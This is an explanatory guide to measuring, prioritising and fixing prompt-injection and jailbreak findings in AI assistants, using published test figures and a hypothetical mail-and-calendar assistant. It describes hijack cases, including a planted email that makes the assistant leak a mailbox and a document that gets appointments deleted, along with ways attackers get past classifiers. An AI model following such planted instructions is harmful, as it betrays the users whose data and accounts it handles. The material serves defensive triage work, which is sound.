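- Settings. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks spread over several messages succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3% of the time, but only 43.5% of the time with its reasoning mode on. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that no public benchmark or model documentation Cisco reviewed showed this kind of difference.
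- Context. This covers the system prompt, earlier messages, files and stored memories. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1's underlying model responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the one used on Claude's website.
- Tools. The report should list the tools that were switched on, whose permissions they used and which actions needed approval.
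- Attempts. The researcher should count the failures too, and give the number of messages in each attempt. In Cisco's study, GPT-5.4 gave way to 2.7% of single-message attacks and 24.7% of longer ones, while Amazon's Nova Micro went the other way, from 64.9% to 30.9%.
- Success criterion. The researcher should fix this before testing. For finding D it could be "a code word from the test mailbox arrives at the outside address".

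### Deciding what counts as a success

A vague criterion for success can more than double the number of attacks that appear to succeed. In a study that began in June 2026, Franco tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and later added Fable 5.1. He used automated attacks to try to get the models to answer 7,826 harmful requests, and a scoring model flagged answers that looked like successes. Five other models, each from a different company, then reviewed the flagged answers. Franco counted an answer as a jailbreak only if at least four of them judged it harmful.

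Of 6,840 flagged answers, 3,217 (47%) held up under this review. Excluding Fable 5.1, the figure is about 37%. The share that held up ranged from 15.5% in one campaign against Opus 4.8 to 93.8% in one against Fable 5.1, so if a tool reports 100 jailbreaks, as few as 16 or as many as 94 may be real.

The judges also disagreed with each other, with individual judges confirming between 20.0% and 66.5% of the flagged answers. In the campaigns that Franco ran against all three models, Opus 4.8 had a success rate of 5.8% under the four-vote rule and 1.4% when all five judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 is the weakest of the three models if two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1 is the weakest if three or more are required. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore influence which model ranked as weakest.

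The panel reviewed only flagged answers, so it couldn't find successes that the scoring model had missed. Nobody has checked a large sample by hand. Franco also tested the models without the filters and monitoring of a finished product.

Findings about a model's actions are easier to judge than findings about its answers. A program can check whether a message arrived or an appointment was deleted, so nobody has to decide whether an answer was harmful enough to count.

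### One success in many attempts

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that an attack succeeds at least once is one minus the chance that every attempt fails. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and one that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance in 50 attempts.

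OpenAI's safety bounty accepts agent hijacks only if they work at least half the time. This threshold suits triage, because a reviewer who tries such an attack five times has at least about a 97% chance of seeing it work. At a 1% success rate, the reviewer would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work.

Attackers can tolerate a low success rate when failures do them little harm. Someone who sends finding D's email to 10,000 users of the assistant, with a success rate of 1%, can expect to compromise about 100 mailboxes, and each failure is only an ignored email. The 50% rule would exclude this attack, although it is far worse than one that works every time but needs a week of preparation per victim. The rule makes more sense when failures hurt the attacker, for instance by alerting the victim or getting the attacker's account banned. A bounty programme can use it to limit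 its workload, but a triager who receives a report of an easy, repeatable attack shouldn't close it just because the success rate is low.

A short test can't reliably show whether an attack's success rate is above or below the threshold either. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of working at least five times in ten, and one with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of working fewer than five times.

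### Why the formula overstates some risks

Published results make it possible to check the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by Gray Swan, VentureBeat covers Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, and Anthropic gives figures for two newer models in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. (A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model before release.)

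| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row because the one-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard targets. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of them came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

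If attempts were independent, an attacker using that scenario would have a 79% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. A triager should therefore calculate this chance from the success rate of the reported attack on the reported product, because the model's average rate is too low for its weak spots and too high for everything else.

### Recent success rates against agents

The Opus 5 system card gives the most detailed recent figures for indirect injection. The table shows the results with extended reasoning switched on. The coding and computer-use tests used probes as safeguards, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

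| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
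| Browser | 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds at least once is often more useful for triage than the share of attempts that succeed. Fewer than 1% of coding attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but a persistent attacker got through at least once in a third of the scenarios without safeguards and in a tenth with them.

The browser result led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The zero success rate depends on auto mode, and without any safeguards attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The result also comes from Anthropic's test of its own product. The attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might do better.

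Still, the improvement over a few months is large. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers who had 200 attempts at Opus 4.6 in its computer-use test had a success rate of 57.1% even with safeguards on. The same model resisted every attempt in a restricted coding environment. A team that used the coding result to estimate the risk to a computer-use agent would have badly underestimated it.

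Anthropic reports that other companies' models did worse than Claude Opus 5 in a test that Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers. The test used 1,130 attacks that had worked on more than one model. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but it tested Claude without extra safeguards and its rivals through their public services, which may have had them.

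Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that the newer model follows some malicious instructions more readily than its predecessors. Low attack success rates on one test don't guarantee low rates on another. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

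### What each remedy changes

In their healthcare example, Nagaraja and Bahsi found that different attacks often pass through the same few points, such as the connectors between the model and its tools. A fix at one of those points can stop attacks that nobody has reported yet. The remedies below start with those that block an attack route completely and end with those that only make an attack less likely to work.

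#### Patching ordinary code

Fixing finding F requires the server to include the customer's identity when it looks up a cached conversation. An engineer can usually write, test and ship such a change within hours or days. The change may make the product slightly slower but doesn't otherwise affect users. Once it is in place, the server will no longer return another company's conversation, however many times someone tries.

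Ordinary bugs can be intermittent too. The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 occurred only when a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, so seeing a few normal pages after the patch would have been weak evidence that it worked. But engineers can read the code and force the bad timing in a test, which they can't do with a model's next answer. The ownership check that OpenAI added for cached data also protects against similar bugs that nobody has found.

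#### Removing a tool or outbound channel

In finding D, the operator can within hours stop the assistant from sending mail to outside addresses, often by changing a setting. This contains the problem and can also become the permanent fix, but users lose a central function, since they want a mail assistant to answer customers. A narrower rule would let the assistant send mail only to addresses the user has typed in herself.

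Either rule closes the route only if it covers every way data can leave. The operator also has to block or restrict links and images, because an attack like EchoLeak needs no outgoing email. Even then, the hostile email can make the assistant give the victim a false summary.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a more selective approach, Microsoft's FIDES, as preventing indirect injection deterministically. FIDES tracks where data came from and restricts what it may influence, a technique called information flow control. A mail assistant built this way could send messages until it read a stranger's email. Such a system takes much longer to build than a switch and also blocks some legitimate work, such as forwarding a new supplier's invoice to an outside accountant.

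#### Requiring specific approval

For finding E, the calendar software should show a confirmation window that lists the appointments by name, and delete them only if the user accepts. This adds a step to every legitimate deletion. The window will probably take days or weeks to design and build, so the operator may want to switch off deletion in the meantime.

Engineers can verify that the calendar rejects any deletion without the user's approval, which permanently prevents silent deletions. The user might still approve a harmful list of deletions, and code review cannot measure that risk.

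#### Adding a classifier

A classifier is a separate model that inspects text or tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. It is often the main option for jailbreaks such as finding C, which have no outbound channel to remove. Eighteen days after the US government imposed export controls, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return with a new filter against the reported jailbreak. A company with an existing filter system can ship a new filter within weeks.

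Classifiers lower an attack's success rate, but the same route can still work. Their effect varies a lot between settings. In the coding test, Anthropic's probes cut successful attempts against Opus 5 by about two thirds. In the computer-use test, they cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by less than a third, and the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded rose from seven to eight. Auto mode performed much better, partly because an attack has to get past checks on both incoming text and outgoing actions.

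Stricter safeguards can block legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards equally robust. If they are, and users were making similar requests, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic sometimes accepts unnecessary blocks deliberately, as when it temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms.

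Changing the system prompt is faster still, and an operator can do it without the model's developer. Before Fable 5.1's launch, Anthropic added instructions to Claude's website prompt to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective, which partly solved the problem. A prompt change is a reasonable first response to finding A but a poor defence against finding D, because the model reads the attacker's text in the same context window as the operator's instructions and may follow it instead.

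#### Retraining the model

Retraining takes longest, and a company that uses another developer's model has to wait for that developer to do it. OpenAI uses an internal attack model, GPT-Red, and has trained every release since GPT-5.3 on the attacks it finds. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. One technique that had worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time now works less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

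GPT-5.6 Sol fails only 0.05% of the time against GPT-Red's direct injections. But in the indirect injection test that Anthropic reports, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 3.1% of the time, and the success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 20.8%. The tests cover different kinds of injection, but the figures suggest that the training helped much more against attacks like GPT-Red's than against attacks from elsewhere.

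Research on smaller models offers a possible explanation. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

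A difference of eight tasks could be chance, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The researchers think this happened because the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked, so the model was trained on thousands of copies and few new ideas. A vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of successful attacks is therefore weak evidence of a durable fix.

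Retraining can also make an agent less useful. Zorz notes that agents hardened with standard methods may learn to give up whenever text looks suspicious, which stops the user's task along with the attack. The researchers' system, PIPETTE, rewards the discovery of new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. One model hardened this way completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before hardening.

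### How many clean retests are enough

Retesting begins with repeating the original attack under the conditions described in the report. The less often the attack used to work, the more consecutive failures are needed as convincing evidence of a fix. An attack with a 1% success rate would fail 60 times in a row 55% of the time even if nobody had fixed anything.

| Success rate before the fix | Failures in a row needed |
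|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

With these numbers, an unfixed product would pass the retest less than 5% of the time. Testers cannot plan the retest if the report leaves out the original success rate.

Retesters can calculate the highest attack success rate compatible with their result. For no successes in 60 independent trials, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 5%. If the true rate were higher, 60 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The bound does not estimate the true rate, which may be zero.

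A retest result applies only to the attacks that the team tried. Testing the same email sixty times gives no evidence about a reworded version. In the Opus 5 browser test, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the attack success rate if every attempt counts as independent. But the attempts came from only 129 scenarios. An estimate of how many new scenarios might fail should use 129 as the number of trials, which raises the upper bound to 2.3%.

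Small differences between two test results are often due to chance. With extended reasoning off, the success rate against Opus 5 in the computer-use test rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic switched the probes on. The rise was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic rightly treats as noise.

### Testing variants and adaptive attackers

A filter may recognise the reported email but miss the same request in a calendar invitation, a shared document or another language. The retest for finding D should include all of these and also try to get the data out through links and images. The variants need to use different techniques, not just different words. One of the attack tools in the retraining experiment passed its variety check by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

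Adaptive attackers, who change their approach after each failure, do much better than fixed lists of attacks. Against agents trained with PIPETTE, off-the-shelf injections worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded against up to 10% of 40 known weak spots. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the researchers chose the weak spots because simple attacks had already worked there on an unprotected model. Even so, a retest with the fixed list alone would have missed these failures.

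Anthropic points out that adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the exact product setup, and repeated attempts may give them away. This is a good reason not to read the results as real-world probabilities, but it applies less to a product that anyone can buy and practise on. GPT-Red practised in a simulation before attacking a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

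The retest should also include ordinary tasks, because an assistant that refuses to read any email with a link would pass the security tests but fail to handle many legitimate emails.

A fix can also disappear in a later version. OpenAI's macOS app shipped without a protection against data leaks that the web version of ChatGPT already had. Model updates can also undo fixes. In Franco's study, the attack success rate in matched campaigns rose from 2.7% for Fable 5 to 8.2% for Fable 5.1, although in one campaign the rate for child safety, a weak point of the older model, fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco used a newer attack model against Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Teams should add every attack they fix to a set of tests that they repeat whenever the model, the system prompt or the tools change.

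Cisco suggests that developers hold back a model for review if the success rate of the most effective kinds of attack rises by more than three percentage points. The idea is sound, but if the old rate was 10%, a team would need about 1,800 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point rise.

### How many serious findings get fixed

Most serious findings about language model products go unfixed, according to the largest recent dataset. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests that the company Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Organisations fixed 38% of the high-risk findings from tests of AI and language model applications, up from 21% in the previous edition but still the lowest rate for any type of test. Testers rated 32% of AI findings high risk, compared with 12%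 of findings overall.

Cobalt sells penetration tests, so it benefits from alarming figures. Its customers also chose to pay for a test, so they are unrepresentative and probably more careful than average.

Cyentia Institute also reports that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings. Comparing the AI findings with those from another type of test is fairer, but the gap is still wide. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* gives fix rates of 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, and 38.4% for AI applications. Cobalt overstates the backlog when it claims that two high-risk AI findings stay open for each one fixed, since its own figures give a ratio of 1.6.

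AI findings that do get fixed take about as long to fix as other findings. The median time to fix high-risk AI findings rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 in 2026, while Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* says the median organisation takes 39 days to fix high-risk findings of all kinds. Many organisations aim to fix high-risk findings in seven days.

These medians exclude findings that are still open, so Cobalt also uses a half-life, the time it takes to fix half of all findings. For high-risk findings, it is 10 days at the best organisations and 249 days at the slowest tenth. Only 38% of high-risk AI findings have been fixed, so as a group they haven't reached their half-life.

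Cobalt reads the rise from 19 to 36 days as a sign of progress. In its view, teams fixed the easy problems first and have now started on those that need a redesign, a vendor's help or retraining. This is plausible, because the share of fixed findings also rose. Alternatively, teams may have closed some reports that had been open since the previous year, which would raise both figures without any change in how quickly they deal with new reports.

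A company's own account of how quickly it fixes findings may be unreliable. In a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners for the same report, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

"Fixed" is also less precise for AI findings than for ordinary bugs. Prompt injection made up 37.6% of the AI findings in Cobalt's data. One team may close a prompt injection report after adding a filter that only lowers the attack's success rate. Another may make its product safe by switching off a tool, but keep the report open because the model still follows injected instructions.

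## Dividing remediation effort among findings

Organisations that fix 38% of their high-risk AI findings leave the other 62% open, whether or not they decided to. A team can choose which findings to fix with a decision tree, which turns a few facts about a finding into an action, or with a formula that compares the harm a fix would remove with the work it takes. It makes sense to use both, because the best-known tree doesn't account for the work and the formula depends on estimates that are often poor.

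### How SSVC works

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision-tree method developed by CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw and looks up the resulting action in a table. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* distinguishes suppliers, who write fixes, from deployers, who install them. The operator of a hosted assistant is both supplier and deployer of its own code, and a deployer of any model it gets from another developer.

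CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* gives suppliers four possible actions:

- Defer: do not work on a fix at present.
- Scheduled: write the fix during regular maintenance, with the usual resources.
- Out-of-cycle: take people away from other projects and release the fix when it is ready.
- Immediate: release a fix as quickly as possible, drawing on everyone available.

The supplier's choice depends on four decision points.

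| Decision point | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Is anyone using the flaw? | None; public proof of concept or well-known method; active |
| Utility | How much does an attacker gain for the effort? | Laborious; efficient; super effective |
| Technical impact | How much control or information does the attacker get? | Partial; total |
| Public safety impact | Could people suffer serious harm? | Minimal; significant |

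Utility depends on whether an attacker can automate the attack and whether each success yields a lot (concentrated value) or a little (diffuse value). An attack with neither automation nor concentrated value is rated laborious, an attack with one of them is efficient, and an attack with both is super effective.

Of the 36 possible combinations of answers, 13 lead to Immediate and only one leads to Defer. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives deployers a different table, in which only three of 72 combinations lead to Immediate. This table keeps the questions about exploitation and automation, and adds questions about how exposed the system is and how badly an attack would affect people's safety and the organisation's essential work. Reserving Immediate for a few cases is reasonable, because it can mean that a deployer pauses normal operations.

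SSVC produces an action instead of a score because, in the words of CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, "Decisions are not numbers." Someone has to convert a score into an action, and the conversion is unreliable near a threshold. CVSS scores are accurate to within about half a point, so CERT/CC calculates that a score of 8.9 has a 40% chance of belonging in the Critical band. A manager who disagrees with an action can also see which answer in SSVC's decision tree produced it.

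Organisations may choose their own set of outcomes to assign to findings. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* uses Track, Track*, Attend and Act. A finding assigned Act requires the attention of an organisation's leaders.

### Findings A, D and F in the supplier's tree

The table below applies the supplier's tree to three findings in the mail and calendar assistant. Finding F has two rows because its result depends on how the analyst reads one word.

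| Finding | Exploitation | Utility | Technical impact | Public safety | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crude language or easily found facts | Well-known method | Laborious | Partial | Minimal | Scheduled |
| D: email that leaks a mailbox | Well-known method | Efficient | Total | Minimal | Out-of-cycle |
| F: cache that mixes up customers, if only attackers count | None | Super effective | Partial | Minimal | Scheduled |
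| F, if accidental disclosure counts | Active | Super effective | Partial | Minimal | Immediate |

"Automatable" needs the most interpretation. CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* defines a flaw as automatable if an attacker can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. The analyst needs only a plausible sketch of each step, not working code. For finding D, the attacker could collect company email addresses, write one message about common office subjects, send it to every address and wait for the recipients' assistants to read it. This sketch is plausible even though spam filters might stop some of the messages.

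Analysts should interpret "reliably" as asking whether the attacker can reliably run the whole campaign, and for D the answer is "yes". CERT/CC accepts unreliable exploitation as a reason to answer "no", and its example is a defence that randomises where a program keeps its data in memory. An analyst might treat a model's random choice of words the same way and conclude that an email with a 1% success rate isn't automatable. But a failed attack on a program's memory often crashes the program, which somebody may notice, while a failed injection usually goes unnoticed.

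The question of automation barely makes sense for finding A, because there is no target to find and nothing to deliver to anyone. A user could write a script that collects a thousand insults in his own session, but it seems wrong to call that an automated attack. The answer doesn't change the action, since A is Scheduled either way. A would be Defer only if the attack were laborious and no well-known method existed, and methods of jailbreaking chatbots are well known.

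D's technical impact is also debatable. CERT/CC counts control as total if the attacker can trigger every action the vulnerable component can perform. If the planted email can make the assistant search and send but not delete, a strict analyst would answer "partial", and D would become Scheduled, the same priority as a chatbot that swears. CERT/CC's *Tree Customization* notes that teams can set different priorities even when their answers match. Its example is a flaw with the same ratings as D in the table (total technical impact, efficient utility and little effect on public safety), which one team might schedule and another handle out-of-cycle.

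F is the hardest finding to classify because "active" exploitation requires evidence that attackers are using the flaw, and F has no attacker. But employees of one company are reading another company's conversations today. A team should count observed harm as active exploitation even if no one intended it, which makes F Immediate.

The tree also gives little weight to privacy. Under CERT/CC's definitions, public safety impact is minimal even if several people lose money they can't easily replace or need counselling, so a leak of personal mail will rarely rate above minimal.

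Analysts can use the deployer's tree to work out what containment achieves. Before containment, D has a well-known method, open exposure, an automatable attack and low human impact, which makes it Scheduled. If the operator blocks every route by which the assistant could send data to outsiders, exposure falls to "controlled" and the analyst can no longer outline an automated theft, so D becomes Defer. CERT/CC says that a deployer in this position may not need the permanent fix, but warns that a firewall rule protects a system only until somebody changes it. The same limit applies to a setting that a product manager can switch back on.

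### The draft tree for agents

An SSVC tree designed for AI agents exists only as an unfinished draft, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, whose introduction still reads "TODO WRITE ME". The contents list of OWASP's AIVSS version 0.8 has no chapter on SSVC, so a team shouldn't treat the draft as part of that scoring system.

The draft has three decision points, which give 27 combinations. Exploitation works as it does in the supplier's tree. The agentic impact level describes how independently the agent acts, from "copilot" through "specialist" to "prime mover". Systemic impact describes how far the damage could spread, from "contained" through "significant" to "critical". The draft uses the usual four actions.

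The mail assistant is probably a specialist, because it uses powerful tools without asking. It is better to treat finding D as a risk to every employee than as one stolen mailbox, because the same email works on all of them and the sender can easily repeat the attack. An analyst could then rate the impact as significant, which makes the priority Out-of-cycle. If the analyst counted only a single user's data, the impact would be contained and the priority would be Scheduled.

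CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends assessing the agentic level once for the whole system, and again after major changes, instead of for every report. This saves work and avoids repeated arguments about the agent. All six findings in the mail assistant therefore share one level, so their priorities can differ only by exploitation and systemic impact. Finding A is Scheduled, and so is D if its impact is contained.

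The agentic level is flawed because an agent with hardly any power to act counts as a prime mover if it adapts continuously to its surroundings and nobody can trace its behaviour. CERT/CC defines a prime mover as an agent that can direct other systems, change its own logic and interact with critical infrastructure, so a chatbot with a long memory shouldn't get that label. Until the draft is finished, the general supplier's tree is the safer choice.

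### A ranking formula

SSVC leaves out how long a fix takes. CERT/CC acknowledges that some patches require rewriting much of a product while others are small, but covers only the priority of building them. A simple formula adds the missing cost:

value per engineer-day = (monthly harm × share of harm the fix removes) ÷ engineer-days

Monthly harm is the number of successful uses per month times the loss per use. If finding D's email empties 100 mailboxes a month and each owner loses 100 units, the monthly harm is 10,000 units. The unit is arbitrary but must be the same for every finding. A CVSS or AIVSS score can't replace the loss per use, because a finding scored 8 isn't twice as harmful as one scored 4.

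The backlog below is invented. The team has 30 engineer-days this month, and fixing everything would take 46.

| Finding | Monthly harm | Share removed | Engineer-days | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: cache that mixes up customers | 15,000 | 100% | 2 | 7,500 |
| D: email that leaks a mailbox | 10,000 | 95% | 5 | 1,900 |
| C: universal jailbreak for cyberattacks | 1,000 to 100,000 | 80% | 20 | 40 to 4,000 |
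| E: document that gets appointments deleted | 600 | 90% | 4 | 135 |
| A: crude language or easily found facts | 50 | 30% | 15 | 1 |
| B: system prompt | 0 | – | – | Document it |

F ranks first on any estimate of C's harm. C would have to cause 187,500 units of harm a month to overtake it, almost twice the top of C's estimated range. D ranks second unless C causes more than 47,500 units a month. Even then, the team has time to fix all three this month, since they take 27 days in total, so F and D get fixed regardless of how much harm C causes.

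C's rank is much less certain. It is second above 47,500 units, third between 3,375 and 47,500, and fourth, behind E, below 3,375. Few teams could say confidently which range applies, because nobody knows how many attackers will use the jailbreak or what they will do with it.

A team that follows the ranking mechanically can still make a mistake. Suppose C causes only 1,000 units of harm. E ranks higher, so the team fixes F, D and E. That leaves 19 days, which is one too few for C, and the only other work is A. Fixing E and A removes 555 units a month. If the team had skipped both and fixed C, it would have removed 800. Ranking by value per day works well when fixes are small compared with the budget, but a 20-day fix in a 30-day month calls for comparing whole plans. (Saving the spare days for next month might be better still, if more valuable work is likely to arrive.)

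If the team fixes C, it has three days left, but E needs four. The team can instead spend half a day switching off the assistant's ability to delete appointments, which stops the harm until someone has time to build a confirmation window. This scores higher than the repair under the formula because it removes all 600 units in less time. But the formula doesn't account for users who now have to delete their own appointments, so the team shouldn't close E as fixed.

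The remaining two and a half days could go to checking C's estimate. Before anyone starts the 20-day fix, a security specialist could spend two of those days comparing the jailbreak's output with what public tools produce. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond those tools, the team can skip the fix, which would have taken most of the month.

The formula also treats all fixes as equally lasting. The corrected cache will still work next year, but attackers may get around a new filter within weeks. A team comparing them should therefore multiply the harm each fix removes by the number of months it expects that fix to last.

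### When severity should override the formula

Monthly harm is an average, so it is a poor guide to rare disasters. A jailbreak with a one in 10,000 chance per month of contributing to a catastrophe that causes 10 million units of harm has an expected monthly harm of 1,000 units. A nuisance that causes one unit of harm to each of 1,000 users every month has the same expected harm. A manager who misjudges the nuisance can correct the estimate after a month of complaints, but nobody can learn the true probability of the catastrophe that way. The people who would suffer from the catastrophe also had no say in the decision.

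A severity floor gives some findings a minimum priority regardless of the formula's result. SSVC already contains something like one. Once a method of exploiting a flaw is public, a flaw with significant public safety impact is Immediate in five of the six combinations of the other inputs and Out-of-cycle in the sixth. If attackers are already using the flaw, it is always Immediate. This would raise finding C's priority if the analyst counted harm to the hospital whose network someone attacks with the assistant's help. Counting that harm is reasonable because CERT/CC's safety definitions include harm imposed on other parties, and it gives C far more weight than a CVSS score of 0.0.

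The danger is that anyone can imagine a catastrophe. If a vivid story were enough to trigger the floor, every researcher would write one, and the formula would never apply. The floor should therefore apply only when all of the following are true:

- the harm would be irreversible and would kill people or damage many lives;
- someone has demonstrated the step that the product contributes, and the later steps need no further unlikely discovery;
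- attackers can't easily get the same help elsewhere;
- the operator can't contain the finding within a day.

Finding C meets the first two conditions if its output would really help someone attack a hospital. The specialist's comparison is meant to establish whether it meets the third, and a team should assume it does until the comparison is finished. Finding A meets none of the conditions, except possibly the last. Finding E could meet the first if patients' appointments vanished from a clinic's calendar, but the operator can switch off deletion in half a day, so E doesn't need the floor.

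The floor should guarantee that work starts by a certain date. It shouldn't give C the whole budget, because F and D together take only seven days to fix and are already hurting people.

### A working policy

The policy below is a synthesis. No published standard contains all of it, and the deadlines are judgements that a team should adjust to its own product.

Containment should come before ranking, so whoever confirms a cross-user finding should be able to switch off the affected tool or feature immediately. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 before it had finished its repair, and Asana did the same with its faulty server. Containment needs an owner and an end date so that it doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

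Teams can set remediation deadlines by class of finding, and the US government provides a useful model. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued a directive on prioritising security updates. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* says the directive applies to government agencies, though CISA encourages others to adopt similar measures. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists deadlines of 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next major upgrade. The deadline depends on whether the flaw is in CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, whether the public can reach the system, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control.

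Finding D would get a deadline of 3 days if its technical impact is total and 14 days if it is partial. If the analyst decided that D wasn't automatable, those deadlines would become 14 and 60 days, so attackers could have six more weeks depending on how the analyst interprets "reliably". F would get 14 days because it has no attacker and so can't be on the list of exploited vulnerabilities. That is far too long for a leak in progress. An operator should use evidence from its own logs instead of that list, which would reduce F's deadline to 3 days. The table adapts these periods to the assistant.

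| Class | Example | Contain within | Fix within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people are being harmed now | F | Hours | 3 days |
| An outsider could take data or do lasting damage | D | 1 day | 14 days |
| An outsider could do damage that the victim can undo | E | 3 days | 60 days |
| A jailbreak may give attackers a dangerous new ability | C | 1 day, including a first expert review | 30 days |
| No harm beyond the user's own session | A, B | – | No deadline |

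These deadlines are ambitious. In Cobalt's data, the median time to fix a high-risk AI finding was 36 days. A team that can't meet the 14-day deadline for D should still meet the one-day containment deadline and report the missed one. If it misses every deadline, people will stop taking them seriously.

**Content problems should go to a safety team with its own budget.** Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all separate content problems from security flaws in some way, and OpenAI's two bounty teams transfer reports to each other. The safety team should handle both A and C, because both require the expertise to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. If the safety team had its own 20 days for C, the security team could fix F, D and E in 11 days and have 19 left for new reports.

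**Jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness belong in one ticket.** Fifty prompts that defeat the same filter are one finding, with the harm from all fifty added together. Two reported prompts are the same finding if one repair would stop both. The organisations that assign CVE numbers use a similar test when they look for what CERT/CC calls "independently fixable vulnerabilities". However, CERT/CC counts a flaw separately for each product it affects.

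Some findings will never be worth fixing, and a team should record these openly, with the reason for leaving each one, the person responsible and the date of the next review. That person should have the authority to pay for the fix, because a triager with no budget can't really accept a risk. CERT/CC stresses that Defer means "do not act at present", and suggests that many organisations will want to resolve such flaws in perhaps 90 days, which is a sensible review interval for A and B. The team should also reopen the record early after events such as a new tool, a stronger model or a public prompt that makes A more serious.

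### Legal deadlines

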